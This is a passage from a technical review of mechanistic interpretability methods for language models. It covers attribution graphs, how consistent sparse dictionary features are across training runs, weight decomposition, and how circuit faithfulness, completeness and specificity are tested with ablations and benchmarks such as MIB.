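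Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Haiku study, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ D(k→l) aₖ, for k = 1 to l

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ the feature activations and ŷₗ the predicted MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The loss again adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error.

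Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model ranked the same next token first on 50% of prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest words. Even so, a model that matches half the time cannot explain a particular answer, so they correct it for each prompt and build an attribution graph:

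1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers.
2. Run the replacement model with those values fixed. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output.
3. Draw an edge from each source s to each later feature t, with strength A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t). Here w sums the direct paths from s to t through the fixed parts of the network. The edges into t add up to its input before the threshold.
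4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Error terms are nodes in the graph with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain where they come from.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could be working out the state first, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. The researchers built a graph from a dictionary of 30 million features and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both led to features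 that promote "Austin". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so it contained both the two-step route and the shortcut.

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's account on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

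Forcing features to negative values is a severe intervention. Swapping features was a more convincing test because the researchers could predict a specific answer. They took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". Haiku then output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. These results are good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, but they do not show how much of the normal answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

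Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Many failures involve attention, which the method holds fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. It therefore misses the interesting part of the mechanism, an induction head, which a search over heads can find. In another failure, on a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node over the scrambled text was an error term.

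The evidence for connections between features is weaker than the evidence for the features themselves. Across prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, but predictions were much worse many layers downstream. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one cause in a toy model whose mechanism is known. Because a feature can write to many layers at once, the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, and common sparsity penalties favor this. The resulting explanation matches the model's output but misdescribes how the model computes it. Interventions on the original model, like the Sacramento swap, are therefore much stronger evidence for a step than its presence in a graph.

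Other groups can now run such analyses. On the website Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open libraries that build attribution graphs for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Do two dictionaries agree?

The main objection to these methods is that the dictionary is itself a trained model, so its features depend on choices unrelated to the network under study, especially the dictionary's size and random initialization.

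Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features and found that 57% of the features in the smaller one had several counterparts in the larger. A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs, so the broad feature ends up representing something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

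The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its random initialization, even when everything else is the same. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B from different initializations and found that only about 30% of the features were shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 (about 45 degrees or less). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The results varied with the type of SAE:

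| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Longer training helped, but about 8% of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens instead of the usual 1 billion.

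The newest study, by Lim and colleagues in November 2026, found a similar pattern in Pythia. It compared three dictionaries at each setting of k. About 64% of features had a match in both other dictionaries at k = 64, and 56% did at k = 128. At k = 256 only 3.4% did, partly because most features had almost stopped activating. Even among the active features, the share was only about 16%. The matches at the two lower settings look genuine, because matched features activated on largely the same tokens and no pair reached the 0.7 threshold for a match when the researchers randomly rotated one dictionary.

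How many features recur across dictionaries depends heavily on the settings, but in these small models roughly half to two-thirds of TopK features do at common sparsity levels. Both teams fed the data to every dictionary in the same order, so agreement would probably be lower between two laboratories working separately.

### Replies to the objection

The unstable features may matter little. In GPT-2 they were mostly rare and tied to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. But average prediction loss is a poor guide to rare capabilities, some of which may depend on features that seldom activate.

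Although the unstable features rarely reappear individually, together they occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where they knew the true features. Features that had their own dimensions reappeared almost every time, while 20 features confined to a shared plane did so only about 25% of the time. Any two non-parallel directions can describe a plane, and each SAE learned a different set. This may not explain every unstable feature in a real model, but it suggests that the region is sometimes a better unit of analysis than the individual direction.

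Dictionaries can also be made more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports much better agreement between SAEs on Gemma 2 2B after a change to the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries, kept those that recurred most often and briefly retrained the result, losing almost no accuracy. Lim and colleagues can use a single dictionary to predict which of its features will recur in others. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Features whose directions are closer to their nearest neighbours are more likely to recur, and this closeness is the best single predictor.

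Circuits can also be traced without a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that ordinary neurons can already give small circuits. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found transcoder features substantially more interpretable than neurons, even after they discarded weak neuron activations. Some researchers instead train the model with mostly zero weights so that its circuits are easier to read, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

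### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. The argument for it, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts it, is that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so that is the natural place to look. Recent versions split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c measures how far the input points along v_c and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. Δ is a small remainder. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements: the pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, each input should need only a few of them, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

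The last requirement distinguishes the approach from a dictionary that only reproduces activations. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example and switch on one at a time, which would reproduce every output but explain nothing about the model.

The methods differ mainly in how they decide which pieces an input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method, which estimated importance from gradients and kept the highest-scoring pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trained a small network to predict importance and tested those predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted to be unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging removals and applied the method to all of their 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.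 The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which a typical token needed 205.

The method could describe the shared previous-token behaviour because a piece can span several heads. One query piece and one key piece accounted for most of this behaviour, and removing their interaction eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it.

The decomposition is far from complete. Keeping only the pieces rated important gave a prediction loss of 2.94 to 3.02, which the original model had reached after about 8 to 12% of its training compute. The original's final loss was 2.71. A longer search for damaging removals also made the decomposition fail, so it does not fully meet the last requirement. Later work has focused on efficiency and scale. *Targeted Recovery* decomposes only the parts of the model used on a chosen set of inputs, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026)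 links each piece to the activations it reads and writes.

With weight decomposition, the number of pieces used seems to depend less on the number available than it does with transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features.

The weight method's results still depend on the random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to its closest counterpart from another start and averaged the cosines, which gave 0.48 for the u vectors and 0.52 for the v vectors. Ordinary transcoders scored higher, at 0.81 for the single-layer type and 0.61 for the cross-layer type. Transcoders trained to match the model's final output, which are closer to the weight method, scored 0.44 and 0.35. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists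 and suggest there may be a range of equally good ones.

### Is a feature the model's own unit?

In the Sacramento swap, changing Haiku's activations changed its answer. That result holds whichever network found the directions, and it would still hold if a second dictionary divided "Texas" differently. But the claim that Haiku contains a "Texas" feature, with the boundaries this dictionary gave it, needs more support. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features that they had assembled by hand, so their evidence supports the claim that Haiku represents Texas more strongly than it supports any individual feature in the group.

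Checking whether a feature recurs across dictionaries is also useful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still gave some features high scores, but few features recurred across dictionaries. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Recurrence is better evidence, but not proof, because dictionaries with the same loss and size can repeat the same mistakes, such as feature splitting or absorption.

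In the main GPT-2 setting, about a quarter of features have no match in a second dictionary trained on the same model. So if a developer fine-tunes a model, trains a new dictionary and cannot find an old feature, the model may not have changed in that respect. To avoid this confusion, researchers can apply the old dictionary to the new model or train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that both models share.

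## How is an attribution tested?

A circuit search returns some circuit for any set of prompts, even if the model has no compact mechanism for them, and a sparse autoencoder returns features even from an untrained network. Both results are therefore hypotheses, which researchers usually test by disabling part of the model and comparing its behaviour with that of the intact model. They need to do this before the model changes as well as after, because a fall in a circuit's score from 87% to 60% after fine-tuning is informative only if the original score was informative.

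### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues presented their indirect object circuit with three criteria for testing it. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit and K a set of components. Running C means ablating everything outside it, and C∖K is the circuit with K also ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

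|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46 out of 3.56, which leaves the 87% mentioned earlier.

A faithful circuit may still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Each is perfectly faithful on its own, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. The completeness criterion exposes this by removing the same components from the circuit and the model. For every K inside C, this gap should be small:

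|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If C is one of the twins and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still succeeds through the other twin, so the gap is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. But a search that built K one component at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. These large gaps mean that the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by the strict definition.

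Minimality rules out padding. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The test first removes a set of other components, K, because components can be redundant. Removing one name mover may change the score little while the others compensate for it, but removing it after the others are gone shows its effect. Every component passed, though removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

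Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the full circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was much less complete.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness experiments test whether the components are sufficient for the capability, and other experiments test whether they are necessary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four versions of these experiments, which differ in the prompt the model runs on and the part of the network the researcher patches.

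| Model runs on | Researcher patches | Expected result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Corrupted values into the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean prompt | Corrupted values into everything else | Behaviour remains | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted prompt | Clean values into the circuit | Behaviour appears | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted prompt | Clean values into everything else | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

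The stricter of the two sufficiency experiments is to patch corrupted values into everything outside the circuit, so that information from the clean prompt can travel only through the circuit. In the other, a researcher patches clean values into the circuit during a corrupted run, and those values can flow into components outside the circuit, which may complete the task.

Necessity experiments need a control, since removing a tenth of a network will damage most of what it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of components of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs:

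necessity = [accuracy(random set removed) − accuracy(circuit removed)] / accuracy(whole model)

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 20) / 90 = 0.56. Without the random set as a control, the circuit would appear to account for (90 − 20) / 90 = 0.78 of the performance.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

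### Self-repair

A model may use a component even if that component has a low necessity score. In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads make the largest direct contributions to the right answer, but removing them all has little effect because backup heads take over. Path patching did not trigger the backup heads because it held the other heads at their original values.

Researchers call such compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It means that ablation measures a net effect:

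measured drop = contribution lost − compensation by other parts

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and other heads supply 1.7 when it is ablated, the measured drop is only 0.3, which understates the head's normal contribution by 85%. The drop still correctly measures how much worse the model performs without the head.

Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution with the drop that follows its removal. A large difference suggests compensation. They can also remove likely substitutes together, as the completeness test does. Searches that judge components one at a time can miss these substitutes.

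*MIB*, the benchmark introduced earlier, found some evidence of this problem. Exact patching of every edge did not always produce the best circuits, even though faster methods only estimate its results. This may be because the effects of removing single edges are a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tests JuntaLearner, a search method that accounts for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner did better than exact patching of single components on a summary measure of faithfulness.

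### Testing the proposed procedure

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the description of what its heads do is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests that description. As Barez and colleagues explain, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent according to the description. If the description is right, the behaviour should persist.

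Take the hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit transmit only the position of the first "John". A simplified test would go like this:

1. Choose a test sentence.
2. Choose another sentence at random in which the repeated name first appears at the same position but all the names are different.
3. Patch the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the second sentence into a run on the first.
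4. Repeat for many pairs and average the logit difference.

The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their experiments predicts a logit difference of about 3.30 (2.31 + 0.99) when both signals are intact, and 2.31 when the name signal is randomised. The hypothesis therefore preserves about 70% of the effect and is evidently incomplete. A better hypothesis would be that the heads transmit both position and name, which would allow replacements only from sentences that match in both.

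The full method applies such replacements throughout the network and treats each path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. A vague hypothesis can also pass too easily. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters to every head, no other input counts as equivalent, so the method replaces nothing. A good score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permitted many replacements.

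Interchange interventions are a more practical test of a proposed procedure. If the hypothesis is right, they should change the answer in the way it predicts. *MIB* gives the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25 the units add up to 12, so the model should carry 1. In 30 + 47 it should carry 0. If some part of the network stores the carry, then replacing its activations in the first sum with those from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

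Patching the carry in addition problems produced the predicted answer 35% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. These results are for the best layer, using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch. The same method reached 88% and 84% on multiple-choice science questions, where the hypothesis was that the model first works out the position of the right option. The low carry scores could mean that the models add in some other way, or that they store the carry somewhere the researchers did not look. MIB also found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating such intermediate steps, which is a reason not to treat a dictionary's features as the model's own variables.

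### Benchmarks

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into weights. Such networks have known circuits but are tiny and unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses each compiled network as a template and trains another transformer whose heads and MLPs play the same roles. The benchmark contains 85 of these models, plus a six-layer model with four heads per layer, trained to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

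*MIB* mainly tests existing language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on indirect object sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the intact model. To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark measures f for circuits containing a share k of the edges, with k running from 0.1% to 100%, and combines the results in two scores:

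CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the model's behaviour, so zero is best. The two can conflict, because a circuit that leaves out opposing heads, such as the negative name movers, can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. On indirect object sentences in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits' preference for the right name, averaged over all circuit sizes, was more than three times the model's own. CMD is the better score for understanding how the model works.

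The table gives CMD for some common methods in every column of results except the first. The first column gives the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, measured on a small model with a known circuit, which MIB's developers trained in the style of *InterpBench*.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Object colours, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
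|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges filtered out | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The last row shows an entry from the 2025 competition that resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, it achieved especially strong CMD scores overall but did badly on the object-colour questions in Llama.

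Even the best method in the table ranks a true edge above a false one only 81% of the time in the model with a known circuit. The near-perfect CMD scores are also less impressive than they look. Because k covers the range from 0 to 1 evenly, circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges contribute very little, even though these small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. A method could fail completely at those sizes, match the model at every larger size and still have a CMD of about 0.01.

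More recent results are for circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, which usually score worse than circuits of edges. *Slaying the Hydra* compares JuntaLearner with another method, MAttr, on all twelve combinations of model and task. The reported totals give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits score higher than the full model.

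Most of these benchmarks test whether a mechanism has been located correctly, but not whether its description is right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test descriptions written by AI agents.

### What replaces the ablated parts

Every one of these scores depends on what the researcher puts in place of the components outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues gave the early warning in 2024. They kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the test, with these results:

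- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With edges at specific word positions, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from another sentence (resampling) instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every word position, and not only at those outside the circuit, lowered it.
- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.
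- Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, instead of dividing one average by another, raised it.

The original 87% is thus one of many scores the same circuit could have received. It is also an average over sentences whose scores varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the model on average by doing far too well on some prompts and far too badly on others.

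Miller and colleagues illustrate a deeper reason for this sensitivity with a compiled model that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head reads position information directly from the input. This information is the same for every prompt, so resampling the connection changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the information, so the connection is included. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks, and the task tested by zero ablation includes working out the position.

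This also explains why ACDC did poorly with corrupted values in the previous year's tests on compiled models by Conmy and colleagues. The reference circuits in those tests were the ones that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly.

In a language model, the choice of ablation method should depend on the claim being tested. Zero ablation suits a claim about everything the model needs to produce the name, including the decision that a name comes next. Replacing a component's activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that decision fixed and isolates the choice between names. Some researchers now report several tests. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT,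 a software library that offers six.

### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Unstable scores would do little harm if they still ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They used four circuits that people had found by hand in small language models and ten from *InterpBench*, and compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit has an advantage.

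Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores, each on a separate set of 100 prompts. Faithfulness, F, was the negative of the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit. Held-out agreement, Q, was the share of new prompts on which the circuit's top answer matched the intact model's, including when the intact model was wrong. On the Greater-Than task, Q was instead the share of answers that named a later year. They always measured Q with resampling, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt. They called a pair of circuits misranked when the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

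They first made alternatives to a known circuit by replacing some of its components, from just one up to 75% of them, with others chosen at random. With resampling, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of these alternatives on the four language-model tasks. They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns which edges to keep) 30 times each on every task. The table shows how often F misranked pairs of circuits from the same method on the language-model tasks, for each of three kinds of replacement value.

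| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Average loss of Q in misranked pairs (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With resampling, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. One point of Q is one prompt in a hundred, so the last column shows that many of these pairs were nearly tied and choosing the wrong circuit made little difference. Serious errors were rarer. Among 15,948 comparisons across the three kinds of replacement, three different versions of the faithfulness score all ranked the worse circuit higher 1,354 times, and in 144 of those cases the loss was at least five points.

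Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit still take inputs from outside it, and the replacement values make those inputs abnormal. One circuit may perform better than another on abnormal inputs without being closer to the model's real mechanism. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, without altering the circuits, and recalculated F. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice of connections to restore put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

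The search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, which makes success easier. Requiring success on new prompts partly guards against luck. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it overturns. As it stands, the result is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit wins, but weaker evidence that distortion caused each error.

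A larger difficulty is that Q also depends on ablation. A circuit cannot run alone, so researchers have to replace the rest of the network with something when they measure the circuit's agreement with the model. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In the resampling column, Q and the score under test use the same kind of replacement, and they disagree partly because one compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only top answers. The 13.2 to 24.4% is therefore best read as the rate at which two reasonable scores disagree. In the other columns, only Q uses resampling, which may exaggerate the errors from using averages or zeros as replacements.

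The models with known mechanisms provide a partly independent check. In one of them, the true circuit agreed with the model on 99.89% of answers. With zero ablation, F still ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the altered circuits that won were on average 61 points worse. No choice of Q could make those rankings correct. With resampling, F ranked an altered circuit above the true one in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten models, and the altered circuits that won were on average worse by about a third of a point or less. These models may make resampling look more reliable than it is, because their training also swapped activations between inputs. Even so, the results are a strong reason to distrust zero ablation for choosing between circuits, and a reason to give little weight to small differences in any faithfulness score.

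### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit can be faithful and necessary for one task simply because every task depends on it. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object sentences and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components by attribution score. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the prompts. They ran this procedure once on attention heads and whole MLPs, and once on individual MLP neurons.

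They then measured how consistent and how specific each circuit was. Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the damage from removing the task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy (own circuit removed) − average drop (another task's circuit removed)

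| Components | Search method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing another task's circuit of attention heads and MLPs hurt a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

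Specificity is low mainly because the circuits overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Even components that belonged to only one circuit of a pair were rarely specific to its task. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

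Removing a whole MLP is a crude experiment because it deletes thousands of neurons, along with any general processing in the same layer. Li and Subramani mostly used zero ablation, which makes the damage worse, but their conclusions held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The neuron results suggest that the models do have task-specific machinery, at a finer scale than whole components. The exception was indirect object sentences, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because that task relies mostly on attention heads, which the neuron circuits don't include.

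Some papers use "specificity" in another sense, which can make a circuit sound better tested than it is. Khadka uses it to mean that a random circuit of the same size does not work. Random circuits scored zero on all seven new tasks in that study. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but a circuit that every task shares would pass the same test. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. A perfectly specific circuit would score 1, while equal damage to all six tasks would give a score of 1/6, or about 0.17.

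Specificity affects what it means for an attribution to last. A circuit made up mainly of MLPs that every task needs will probably still be necessary after fine-tuning, but that would reveal little about the capability. A circuit of neurons, by contrast, may seem to change between two versions of a model only because the researcher used different prompts.

### What to establish before the model changes

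The evidence needed for an attribution depends on the claim. If a set of components is responsible for a capability, removing it should do more harm than removing a random set of the same size, and should harm that capability more than others. If the set is sufficient, it should reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts, with more than one kind of replacement value for the other components and without large errors that cancel out. Showing that the set is complete also requires searching for substitutes and finding none. Showing what procedure the components carry out requires interventions that change the answer in the predicted way. Even if a circuit passes these tests, a different circuit may pass them too.

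Researchers also need to know how much their results vary even when the model stays the same. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts, and reporting which findings persist. Results can also vary greatly between methods. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same model and task, the two circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. Someone who used EAP-IG before fine-tuning and RelP afterwards could therefore mistake a difference between the methods for a drastic reorganisation of the model.

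The remedy is to analyse the original model at least twice, with the same method and fresh prompts, before analysing the fine-tuned model. If the two circuits from the original overlap by 0.80, an overlap of 0.75 with the fine-tuned model's circuit would be little evidence of change, but an overlap of 0.40 would need an explanation.

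## How can one tell whether two circuits are the same mechanism?

Researchers usually compare two circuits by counting the edges they share. Suppose a circuit extracted before fine-tuning and one extracted afterwards have 1,000 edges each, with 200 in common. Together they contain 1,800 different edges, so their overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is:

200 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 200) = 200 / 1,800 = 0.11

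That number is hard to interpret without two baselines, one of which is the overlap expected by chance. If the model has 100,000 edges, two random sets of 1,000 share 10 edges on average, which gives an overlap of 10 / 1,990, or about 0.005. The circuits evidently share far more edges than random sets do.

The other baseline is the overlap between repeated extractions from the unchanged model. If two such extractions share only 600 edges, their overlap is 600 / 1,400 = 0.43, which is the practical ceiling. An overlap of 0.11 is well below that, so extraction noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

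Circuit size affects both baselines. When two circuits each keep a share p of the model's edges, their chance overlap is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 1% and 0.18 when p is 30%. Unequal sizes also limit how high the overlap can be. A 500-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.5 with it, so it helps to report what share of the smaller circuit the larger one contains.

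### How much extraction varies in an unchanged model

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the ceiling directly. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object sentences, subject–verb agreement and the Greater-Than task. For each model and task, they made 100 bootstrap prompt sets by drawing at random from the original set, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole circuit search on each set.

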